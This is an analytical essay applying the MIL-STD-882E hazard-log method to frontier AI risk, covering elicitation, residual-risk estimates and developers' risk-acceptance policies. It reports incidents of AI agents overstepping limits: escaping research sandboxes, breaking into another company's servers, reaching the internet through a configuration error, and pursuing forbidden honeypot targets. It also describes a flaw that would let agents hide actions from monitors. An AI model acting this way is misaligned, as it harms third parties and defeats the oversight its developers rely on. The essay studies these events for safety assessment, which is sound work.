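The numerical claims weaken with any change that takes the system outside the tested configuration, or any shift in what users ask. Undiscovered capabilities also threaten these claims, because a developer can't sample requests for an ability it doesn't know the model has.

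The strength of a claim also affects the risk code. When a hazard arises mainly from misuse, the developer usually has no defensible figure and must use the levels defined in words. Appendix B's advice to treat insufficient evidence as risk then favors choosing a higher level.

The invented mitigations in the record of agents acting outside their authorized scope were single-use credentials and a monitor that halts runs. The verification entry for the credentials could state that inspectors checked every test server and that every attempt to reuse a credential failed. The entry for the monitor could state that it halted all 3,000 staged breakouts using the methods on an attached list, and therefore misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 such breakouts at 95 percent confidence. This entry should also state that the developer has no such figure for other methods, or for agents that can tell a staged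 breakout from a real opportunity.

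## Capabilities discovered after release

Another argument against closure is that the log may always be missing some hazards. A developer can close only the hazards listed in its log, and nobody fully knows what a released model can do. If both are true, closing every record would not show that the model is safe.

That conclusion applies to the list as a whole, and a gap in the list doesn't make any particular record wrong. If mechanics find a cracked wing spar on the transport aircraft, the record for its hydraulic hose is still accurate. A newly found ability undermines an existing record only when it bears on the same mishap. For example, if agents turned out to be much better at finding software flaws than the tests had shown, the probability in the developer's record for agents acting outside their authorized scope would be too low.

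MIL-STD-882E allows for an incomplete hazard log, since it requires a new risk acceptance for each new hazard found in service. AI models pose a harder problem, because it may not be possible to limit how serious the hazards discovered after release will be.

### New knowledge and changed systems

When people report that a model "can now" do something, they may be describing quite different events:

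| Event | Weights | Prompts, tools and other software | Meaning for the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks a new kind of question and gets a dangerous answer | Same | Same | New evidence about the recorded configuration |
| A customer connects the model to a laboratory robot | Same | Changed | A new configuration, unless the record already covers it |
| The developer trains the model further | Changed | Same or changed | A new configuration |

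A dangerous answer reveals something that was already true of the system recorded in the hazard log. Further training produces a different system, so an ability gained that way doesn't show that the original entry was wrong.

The laboratory robot is harder to classify. The customer has changed the system, but the weights already contained what the model needed to operate a robot, and the developer's testers could have discovered this by connecting one themselves. Testers therefore try to elicit a model's abilities before release by testing it under more favorable conditions than a plain question provides.

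### How elicitation raises measured ability

Testers have four main ways to elicit an ability. They can change the prompt, for instance by including solved examples. They can give the model tools and a better harness, the software that passes inputs to the model, carries out its commands and determines how much of its earlier work it can see. They can train it a little further on that kind of task. Or they can let it use more computation, by working longer or by making many attempts and keeping the best one.

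*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) compared such techniques by estimating how much more training computation a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without them. For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so on those tests the tools improved Toolformer as much as increasing its training computation more than 20-fold would have.

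| Technique | Equivalent increase in training computation | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 times on one language benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 times on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Training to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 times on facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1 percent | Unchanged |
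| An agent that learns from its failed attempts | Over 10 times on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker | Over 26 times on a math benchmark | About 0.05 percent | 200 times |

Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other researchers' papers and had little confidence in any single one. The gains also tended to be narrow, and it was unclear how much several techniques would achieve together. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so the table shows what worked in 2023. The costs matter most for a hazard log, because many organizations that couldn't afford to train a frontier model could afford to improve one. This meant that people outside the developer could also discover what its model could do.

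More recent measurements show how much models' test results depend on computation. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models narrow cybersecurity tasks and varied how many tokens (short pieces of text) they could use per task. For about 8 percent of the tasks, the models succeeded only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. A tester who stopped at 5 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

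Success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time AISI doubled the token budget. If each doubling added 3 points, going from 2.5 million to 100 million tokens, a little over five doublings, would add about 16 points. Large budgets can be affordable for a single user, since runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Repeating the runs often enough to estimate the success rate reliably costs far more, so testers may have a stronger reason to economize than an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

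Testers may also deliberately restrict what models can use. When AISI estimated the longest cybersecurity tasks that models could complete, it limited the models to 2.5 million tokens and a simple harness. It acknowledged that this understated their abilities, but without the token cap the latest models succeeded too often for it to calculate a limit. This approach is sensible for comparing models, but for a hazard record the developer needs results from the most favorable conditions that users could create.

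### Two comparisons made at one time

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an AI agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports two headline scores for Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026. It obtained 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another, and published both scores on the same day.

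Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its private reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories instead of leaving the model to manage them through its notes. The two headline scores also come from different settings for reasoning effort, maximum for the first and high for the second, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of the harness alone. ARC Prize's results at matching settings separate the two influences:

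| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 percent | 98.6 percent |
| High | 54.8 percent | 99.9 percent |
| Medium | 38.6 percent | 98.4 percent |
| Low | 17.5 percent | 98.0 percent |
| None | 35.2 percent | 96.7 percent |

The better harness added 36 percentage points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort, so a tester who chose the weaker one would have underestimated the model. The better harness also cost less at every setting, whereas in the 2023 survey, techniques with larger gains tended to cost more.

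In a second comparison, spending and repeated attempts accounted for the difference in results. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model must write a proof or disproof that a computer can check. A pre-release version of Astra got one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and solved two.

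Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different harnesses, which solved three more problems and brought the total solved to five. Every solution to those three cost more than $300, ranging from $363 to $1,384. Money wasn't the only obstacle, because Astra solved two of the problems in only one of three attempts each and the other in two of four. The attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run, and 63 problems remained unsolved. Because Epoch AI changed the budget, the harness and the number of attempts together, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

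Both comparisons show how strongly a measured ability depends on test conditions, but neither shows people gradually discovering more about a released model. ARC Prize reported both results together, and Epoch AI tested a version that was not yet on sale. Later progress on the same problems can also mislead. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Those proofs came from another model, which OpenAI had not released, so they are not evidence that Astra could do more than its testers thought.

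### Released models that turned out to do more

A clearer case of discovery after release involves an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 13.3 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with ARC Prize's official harness of the time. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its models' low scores puzzled the company, which examined some of the attempts. The harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness had also deleted the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters.

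OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and summarized old moves instead of losing them. The same model then scored 38.3 percent while writing about a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI ran this comparison itself and had an obvious interest in a higher score, although ARC Prize later found a similar effect with Astra.

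OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. In a hazard record that covered those products, the better score would count as new knowledge about an unchanged system, because customers had already been using a more capable system than the official score suggested. If the record covered only the official harness, the score would count as a result for a new configuration.

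Another surprise came in July 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. He had found it with Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model whose system card had appeared in June. The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, such as x² + 3y. It held that if a map's Jacobian determinant, a measure of how the map stretches space, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo it. The problem had been open since 1939, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the counterexample with separate proof software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

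The counterexample is correct, but it is harder to establish how much of the work the model did. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) warns that such announcements often omit the failed attempts, the cost and the amount of human guidance. A developer could log the result as evidence that an expert working with Fable 5 can find such a counterexample, but not as a success rate for the model alone.

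Fable 5 also scored zero on the Erdős benchmark. The problems were different, and the model had to write each proof in a form a computer could check, which can take more work than finding the argument. But several weeks after Fable 5 had helped to solve an important open problem, a developer relying on that score would have judged it incapable of solving such problems.

A new harness does not always produce large gains. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether models performed better in their developers' own coding agents than in the simpler harnesses METR normally uses. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 apparently did not. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* likewise found that changing the harness moved a model's pass rate on coding tasks by at most 8 percentage points, although tokens per solved task varied by up to a factor of 40. One explanation that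 fits both results is that a new harness helps most when the old one left out something the model needed, such as its own earlier reasoning, and testers may not notice the omission until someone fixes it.

### Estimating what the tests have missed

Statisticians use the Good-Turing estimate, described in *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), to judge how much a sample has missed. It puts the chance that the next trial will show a new kind of thing at roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of trials.

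Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test sessions with a model and sorts the failures into kinds. Many kinds appear repeatedly, but 12 appear only once, each in a different session. The estimated chance that another session will show a new kind of failure is 12/10,000, or 0.12 percent, which is about one session in 833. If customers then used the model in the same way for a million sessions a day, about 1,200 sessions a day would show a kind of failure that did not appear in the test.

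The rule works because any session can be treated as the one a tester sees after all the others. Twelve of the 10,000 sessions show a kind of failure that appears in none of the other 9,999, so 12 in 10,000 would have surprised the tester.

If a kind of failure has probability p in each session, the chance that it appears exactly once in n sessions is n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds seen exactly once. Dividing by n gives the sum of p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance that a session shows a kind absent from n − 1 others. This chance can therefore be estimated from the number of kinds seen once, without knowing how many kinds exist or how common each one is.

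Böhme applied the estimate to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds automatically generated inputs to other software to try to make it crash. Even if no input has caused a crash, there is a residual risk that the next one will. To bound that risk, Böhme counted the different paths that inputs took through the software. Any input that causes the first crash must take a new path, so the chance that the next input takes a new path is an upper limit on the chance that it causes a crash.

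In his example, a fuzzer tested a widely used image-reading library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the chance had fallen to about 8 in 10 million. An engineer could use that figure to decide whether another day of testing is worthwhile.

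The usual formula can give too high an estimate when one trial shows several new things. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of a single run that reaches 23 pieces of code for the first time. The formula gives an estimate of 23, but a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the trials that contain at least one thing seen only once. If the developer's 12 rare failures had come from only 8 sessions, this method would give 8/10,000, or 0.08 percent.

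For an AI model, an analyst also has to decide what counts as a kind of failure. Software can identify an execution path automatically, but "the agent leaves its test environment" could be one kind of failure or twenty, depending on whether the analyst separates the routes it took. Finer categories usually produce more kinds seen only once, which raises the estimate. The estimate also does not account for severity, so the next new failure could be a formatting error or a break-in at another company.

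### Why a new elicitation method voids the estimate

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that future trials come from the same source as past ones, so Böhme limits his claims to inputs the fuzzer can generate. He compares the problem to surveying insects with a net that lets small species through, or with a lamp that doesn't attract some species. A larger catch improves the estimate for species the net can hold but gives no information about the rest.

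Even one team's methods can change during a test. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) examined fuzzers that use earlier results to choose later inputs. As these fuzzers learn, they become more likely to find a particular error, so a simple estimate of that likelihood from early trials can be too low. People who attack AI models also learn from their earlier attempts.

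A new elicitation method can make later use differ much more from the original test. Suppose the 10,000 sessions in the example allowed the model only to write text, and a customer then connects it to a command line, where it can delete files. The original test could not have included file deletion, so its 12 rare failures provide no information about that hazard, and neither would ten million more text-only sessions. If the first 200 sessions with the command line showed 6 new kinds of failure once each, the estimate for that setup would be 3 percent, or 25 times the old figure.

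The ARC-AGI-3 result is a real example of the same problem. Under the old harness, frontier models never got past the first level of one game. A tester could have run it thousands of times and catalogued everything the models did until new behavior became rare. The estimate of unseen behavior would have approached zero, which would have been correct for that harness, but it would not have covered anything GPT-5.6 Sol later did on levels two to six.

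A developer can still use Good-Turing estimates in a hazard log if it calculates them separately for each configuration and elicitation method. The estimates can help the developer decide when more testing of the same kind is no longer worthwhile. But a low estimate for one method is no reason to expect that a different method will reveal little.

### Aircraft also hold surprises

Engineers also find new hazards in aircraft already in service, yet they still close hazard records for those aircraft. Nimrods had been flying for more than 30 years when fuel ignited on a hot pipe in one of them, XV230. If an incomplete list of hazards ruled out closure for AI models, it would seem to rule it out for aging aircraft too.

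The comparison is partly right, but the two accidents described earlier are poor examples of unlisted hazards, because both hazards were already recorded and the people responsible had misjudged them.

Engineers can also limit an aircraft's unexpected behavior in ways that have no close equivalent in a neural network. They know its parts and can work out most of what each one might do. A hydraulic hose can leak, burst or come loose, but it can't develop a new function. Corrosion and fatigue take time, and inspectors can look for them, as the mechanics did with the stuck valves in the invented example. The energy and materials on board limit the damage, and a crash usually involves only one aircraft.

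Model weights have no parts list that anyone can read. Unlike physical hardware, they don't wear out, so an unchanged model under unchanged conditions should be no more dangerous after ten years than on its first day. But people keep learning how to use the model better, and that knowledge spreads faster than corrosion. Once someone publishes a better harness, every customer who can change the same settings can use it that day.

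Limits on what a model's unexpected capabilities can do therefore have to come mostly from outside the weights. The most dependable limits restrict what the model can reach. An agent with no route to a hospital's network can't damage the hospital's computers, however skilled it turns out to be. This protection depends on how well the engineers know the routes, as the agents that escaped OpenAI's research environment showed.

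A developer can also limit computation. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that AISI has started testing models at several token budgets to find "minimum informative budgets" and check whether the models' abilities stop growing as the budget rises. If they level off at 20 million tokens, the developer has some reason to think that a user with 200 million will find little more, at least with the same harness. In AISI's simulated attacks on computer networks, though, performance would probably have kept improving beyond 100 million. In that case, the developer would do better to cap each user's tokens than to assume that performance levels off, although users could get around the cap with extra accounts.

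Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", under which protective measures would take effect before a model reached the level of ability considered dangerous. Structural engineers similarly build a wing to withstand more than the heaviest load they expect, but they can base that margin on measured loads and the known strength of the metal. AI developers have no comparable basis for choosing theirs, because the effect of a new harness on a model's score has ranged from almost nothing to a tripling.

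All of these limits except the buffer depend on the developer running the model on its own servers. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control and has to choose its buffer before release, allowing for the tools, computation and further training that other people may add. In the 2023 survey, further training typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

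## Whether accepting the risk closes the hazard

MIL-STD-882E lets an authority accept whatever risk remains, even though incomplete tests and undiscovered abilities leave the developer unsure how large that risk is. This rule supports the strongest argument that a developer can close every AI hazard in its log.

### Closing by signature

The argument starts from the standard's definition of acceptable risk, which leaves the judgment to the authority. The authority may accept a risk in any cell of the risk matrix. Even the worst code, 1A, is a High risk that the authority may accept once the users' representative concurs. After that, the record needs no further action until the system or the evidence changes, so it is closed in the broadest sense.

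On this view, weak evidence about AI safeguards raises the code but never prevents closure. If a developer can claim only that a filter misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests, it records the risk on that basis and asks someone to accept it. The invented transport aircraft made its test flights with an unreliable prototype valve under a similar risk acceptance.

This argument has merit, because measuring a risk and deciding whether to take it are separate jobs, and somebody would have to make the decision even if the measurements were perfect. A log that kept every uncertain hazard open would also be a poor guide to where work was needed, since nearly every record for a frontier model would be open.

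### What the signer has to know

The main objection is that an authority can accept only a risk that somebody has stated. The standard requires the risk to be defined at the time of the decision using the severity and probability tables, the risk codes and the software criteria, unless the Department has formally approved alternatives (the wording is reproduced on AcqNotes, a reference site on defense acquisition). The authority therefore accepts something like "1C for flight tests", and the tables have no row for "unknown".

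The requirement makes it possible to tell when a risk is higher than the authority accepted. Suppose the authority had signed a hydraulic record that read "fire possible, likelihood unknown". When mechanics later found valves stuck open, their finding would not have contradicted the record, and nobody could have shown that the risk was higher than the authority had accepted. The acceptance would therefore have stayed in force whatever the evidence.

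A record for AI agents may also lack a limit on severity, because the Catastrophic category has no upper bound. The number of people on board gives the signer a rough limit for a fire aboard an aircraft, but there is no such figure for an agent that might reach computers its developer cannot name in advance.

### Recording the uncertainty

Defenders of acceptance can reply that a developer can document uncertainty and an authority can accept it. The simplest way to do this is to assume the worse case. For critical software, the standard already treats unfinished analysis as a High risk, which someone may then accept.

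OpenAI did something similar with its model Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level on its scale of cybersecurity ability. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then began requiring monitoring whenever Astra used tools, not only in training and evaluation. It did not conclude that Astra had reached Critical until September 1.

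A developer can tell the signer more by recording several estimates and how likely it thinks each is. Suppose it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that its agents break into another company in 1 of every 10,000 test campaigns, and a 10 percent chance that they do so in 1 of every 20. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0051, or about 1 in 200. In the standard's example bands, that is Occasional, code 1C, a High risk. About 98 percent of the average comes from the pessimistic estimate. If more tests ruled that estimate out, the code would fall to 1D, a Serious risk.

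Later evidence can contradict a record of this kind. If the next campaign ended in a break-in, the probability that the pessimistic estimate is right would rise from 10 percent to about 98 percent, and the average would rise to about 1 in 20, which is code 1B. The old and new codes are both High, but the risk would be nearly ten times what the authority had accepted, so somebody would have to accept it again.

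This answers the objection for probability, but it relies on a judgment about weights, such as the 10 percent in the example. A developer that gave the pessimistic estimate a weight of 1 percent would get an average of about 1 in 1,700 and code 1D without running any more tests. Developers usually want the lower code, so the record should include who chose the weights and why.

The reply works less well for severity. Nobody can average over outcomes that nobody has thought of, and a newly discovered ability may make such an outcome possible. The developer can still limit severity by restricting what its agents can reach. The risk the authority accepts would then depend mostly on whether the network controls work, which would matter more than any measurement of the model.

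Also, accepting a risk closes its record only when the authority knows how uncertain the estimate is and has decided that no further work is worth doing. If affordable tests could reduce the uncertainty, the authority may reasonably let the program proceed while the tests continue, but the record stays open because it still needs work. That is why the hydraulic record's status during the flight tests was "Open, risk accepted for flight tests only".

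### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect on July 8. Under it, Anthropic's own experts draft a risk report that covers all of its public models and some internal ones. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead.

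They must disclose their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in the decision. This argument holds that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models pose anyway.

The report has to describe the threats considered, the test results, the mitigations and how well they work. It must also assess the risk that remains from each threat after mitigation and explain why the benefits justify the risks. An acceptance authority under MIL-STD-882E would want most of this, plus a separate entry for each hazard and configuration.

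Outside review is required in two cases: when the Trust asks for it, and when the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research organization, welcomed the reports but observed that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

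Anthropic must publish a new report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analyzed, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. An accident alone does not require a separate analysis. If an agent no more capable than those already analyzed broke into another company, the analysis could wait for the next report unless the event led Anthropic to make such a determination about an internal model. MIL-STD-882E, by contrast, requires a new risk acceptance when evidence from service shows that a known risk is higher than the authority accepted.

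The risk Anthropic will accept also depends on its competitors. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did, but the current version does not. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes its lead is significant. The same model, with the same test results, could therefore be unacceptable in March and acceptable in June because a rival had caught up. An authority under the military standard may also weigh such things, since the definition of acceptable risk does not restrict the reasons for accepting a risk, but the risk code in the log would not change.

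### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) gives the decision to the company's leadership. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. Leadership must judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

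A new decision is due when a model reaches High or Critical ability in a field such as cybersecurity. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that the framework did not yet specify how to respond to a Critical model. Astra became the first such model on September 1, 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had reached Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI seems to have worked out what a Critical model required while judging whether Astra met the requirement.

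OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, adds a safety review before a model can move from one stage to the next, such as from research to internal use. This resembles the standard's rule that an authority must accept the risk before each new exposure.

### The EU Code of Practice

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act for models that pose "systemic risk". Each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, applies them and reports to the European Commission's AI Office.

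OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company carries this out. OpenAI assesses the models it has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally that might get around human oversight. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or if new integrations increase the risk. These two triggers correspond to the weights and tools in a hazard record's configuration field. Of the three sets of rules, the Code therefore comes closest to tying acceptance to a configuration.

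| Rules | Who accepts the risk | Evidence | What forces a new decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Authority designated by the Department, with users' concurrence for Serious and High risks | Risk code and configuration record for each hazard | A new exposure, a new hazard or a revised risk |
| Anthropic's policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk report organized by threat | Three to six months passing; a much more capable or more dangerous model |
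| OpenAI's framework | Company leadership, advised by an internal group | Tests of ability and of safeguards | A capability threshold; since November, a published rule for each new stage |
| EU Code, as Blockport describes OpenAI's duties | The developer | Model report | Six-monthly reassessment; changed abilities; riskier integrations |

Under all three sets of AI rules, the developer accepts the risk of its own product. Under the military standard, the users' representative must also agree, because the users, not the officials who buy the system, are exposed to the risk. This gives users the power to refuse it. Hugging Face had no power to refuse the tests that led agents into its servers.

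### The restart of August 28

OpenAI's incidents in the second half of 2026 show how these decisions work under pressure. Each can be used to update the worked record for agents acting outside their authorized scope, which was open in late August with no risk acceptance.

After the July breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. It then let workloads resume one at a time. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI reported on September 1 that it had restarted that run on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

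The two posts make it possible to separate what OpenAI had installed or tested from what it still planned:

| Measure | What OpenAI reported | What the report supports |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger isolation for runs that execute untrusted code | Required, though many workloads were still paused on August 18 because they did not meet the new requirements | Installed where work had resumed |
| Network controls | In place for higher-risk work, and designed so that one compromise would not open a way to the internet | Installed; neither post gives test results |
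| Attacks by OpenAI's testers on the research environments | Carried out during the two-week pause | Tested; neither post gives results |
| Monitoring of training and evaluation runs that use tools | Required for GPT-5.6 Sol and anything more capable | In operation |
| Training Astra to respect limits | No violations in two sets of tests | Tested on one model |
| Continuous simulated attacks by AI models | Investment in automation | Planned |
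| Better collection and monitoring of security logs | Work under way | Incomplete |

Most of the reported evidence on the research environment verifies that measures were present. Validation was strongest for Astra's own behavior. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation its agents had been running in July and turned them into "honeypot" tests, which put a tempting but forbidden target in front of a model. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went for the target in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did.

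A result of zero failures is hard to interpret without the number of tests. After 100 tests with no failures, the true failure rate could still be 3 percent. On September 9, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh the results alongside evidence that the model can recognize tests. The honeypot results also provide little evidence about the other models that OpenAI trains in the same research environment.

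The September 1 post does not name anyone who accepted the risk of restarting the run. Its statement that the safeguards are sufficient is about releasing Astra to customers, which is a different exposure. In a hazard log, the training run would have needed a separate entry with a code, a configuration and the name of whoever accepted the risk.

### The escape of September 20

Just over three weeks after the restart, a research model in training exploited a configuration error in OpenAI's network and gained limited access to the internet. The Chinese technology site IThome dates the event to September 20. The Greek technology site InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that the model reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI contained the incident and again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models.

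The monitoring worked better than the isolation. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system flagged the event within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In August, OpenAI had set a target of issuing alerts within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from July through the new system. It raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That would have left ample time to intervene, but the replay was an easy test because engineers had improved the monitoring with this incident in mind. The September alert is better evidence because nobody had staged the event, but it is still a single success. By the same reasoning as the 3/n limit,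 one success in one trial is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a monitor that misses 19 escapes in 20. People might also never learn of escapes that the monitor missed.

Whether September brought back the same hazard depends on how the record describes it:

| Field | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Capable agents on infrastructure with a route to the internet | Capable model on infrastructure with a route to the internet |
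| Mode | Cybersecurity test | Training |
| Causal factor | Vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure | Configuration error |
| What the model reached | Another company's production servers | A public chatbot service |

If OpenAI had logged the hazard as "vulnerable shared infrastructure", it could have closed that record in August and opened a new one in September. The log would have shown two unrelated problems, each with its own repair. If it had logged the hazard as the route to the internet, it would have reopened the July record in September and added a new causal factor. The second description fits the standard better because the condition was the same both times. It is also more useful to readers because it shows that removing one cause had not removed the hazard.

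The difference in mode still matters because an acceptance for cybersecurity tests would not have covered training runs, so the record would have needed a separate acceptance for each mode. A second record, for a model's disposition to exceed its limits, would also need an update, since in both cases a model used an opening it was not supposed to use.

The second pause was the right response under the standard. New evidence had shown that the risk was higher than OpenAI assumed at the restart, and OpenAI stopped the exposure until it could decide again.

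### The second restart

Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days. This time OpenAI published more about its tests. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environments, and they succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed training.

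This was much stronger evidence than OpenAI had published before the August restart, because somebody had attacked the controls and reported what happened. But the tests found faults, and the count of clean trials has to start again after a repair. The Tribune's account describes testing, repairs and then the restart, and mentions no second round of attacks on the repaired environment. OpenAI also said only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open a difficult route or one that the monitors would notice.

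One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's programmers had fixed the root cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. A hazard log that listed the fix as complete in February would have been wrong for every company still running the old release.

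METR and Redwood Research, the groups that had investigated the July breach, reported on October 22 that an earlier pilot review had found several new vulnerabilities inside OpenAI. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, which weakens any argument that relies on the monitors to catch an escape. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. In a hazard log, the patched vulnerabilities would have the status "mitigation reported, verification outstanding".

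InfoCom reports that Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by six weeks for new advanced models, and that the company described the decision as independent of any security incidents. A pause made in response to a logged hazard ends when someone has dealt with the hazard and accepted the remaining risk. If no hazard prompted the delay, there is no such test, so a hazard log couldn't justify ending it or show that it had ended too soon.

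### From October to December

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28 during the second pause, said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". A developer that wrote a full safety case for a training run would have to state the configuration and the remaining risk, which would give an authority something definite to sign.

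Outside evaluators gained a larger role in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside its laboratories. Apollo's part is close to an independent verification entry in a hazard log. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo's team will examine four claims over four months, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

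However, the assessors cannot withhold concurrence, and their access is limited. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

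By late October, OpenAI had told over 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. In November, California sued the company, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The figure of 80 is an allegation, and neither number can be converted to a rate without the total number of runs. Still, anyone who had accepted the risk in August assuming the July incident was rare would have had good reason to reassess it.

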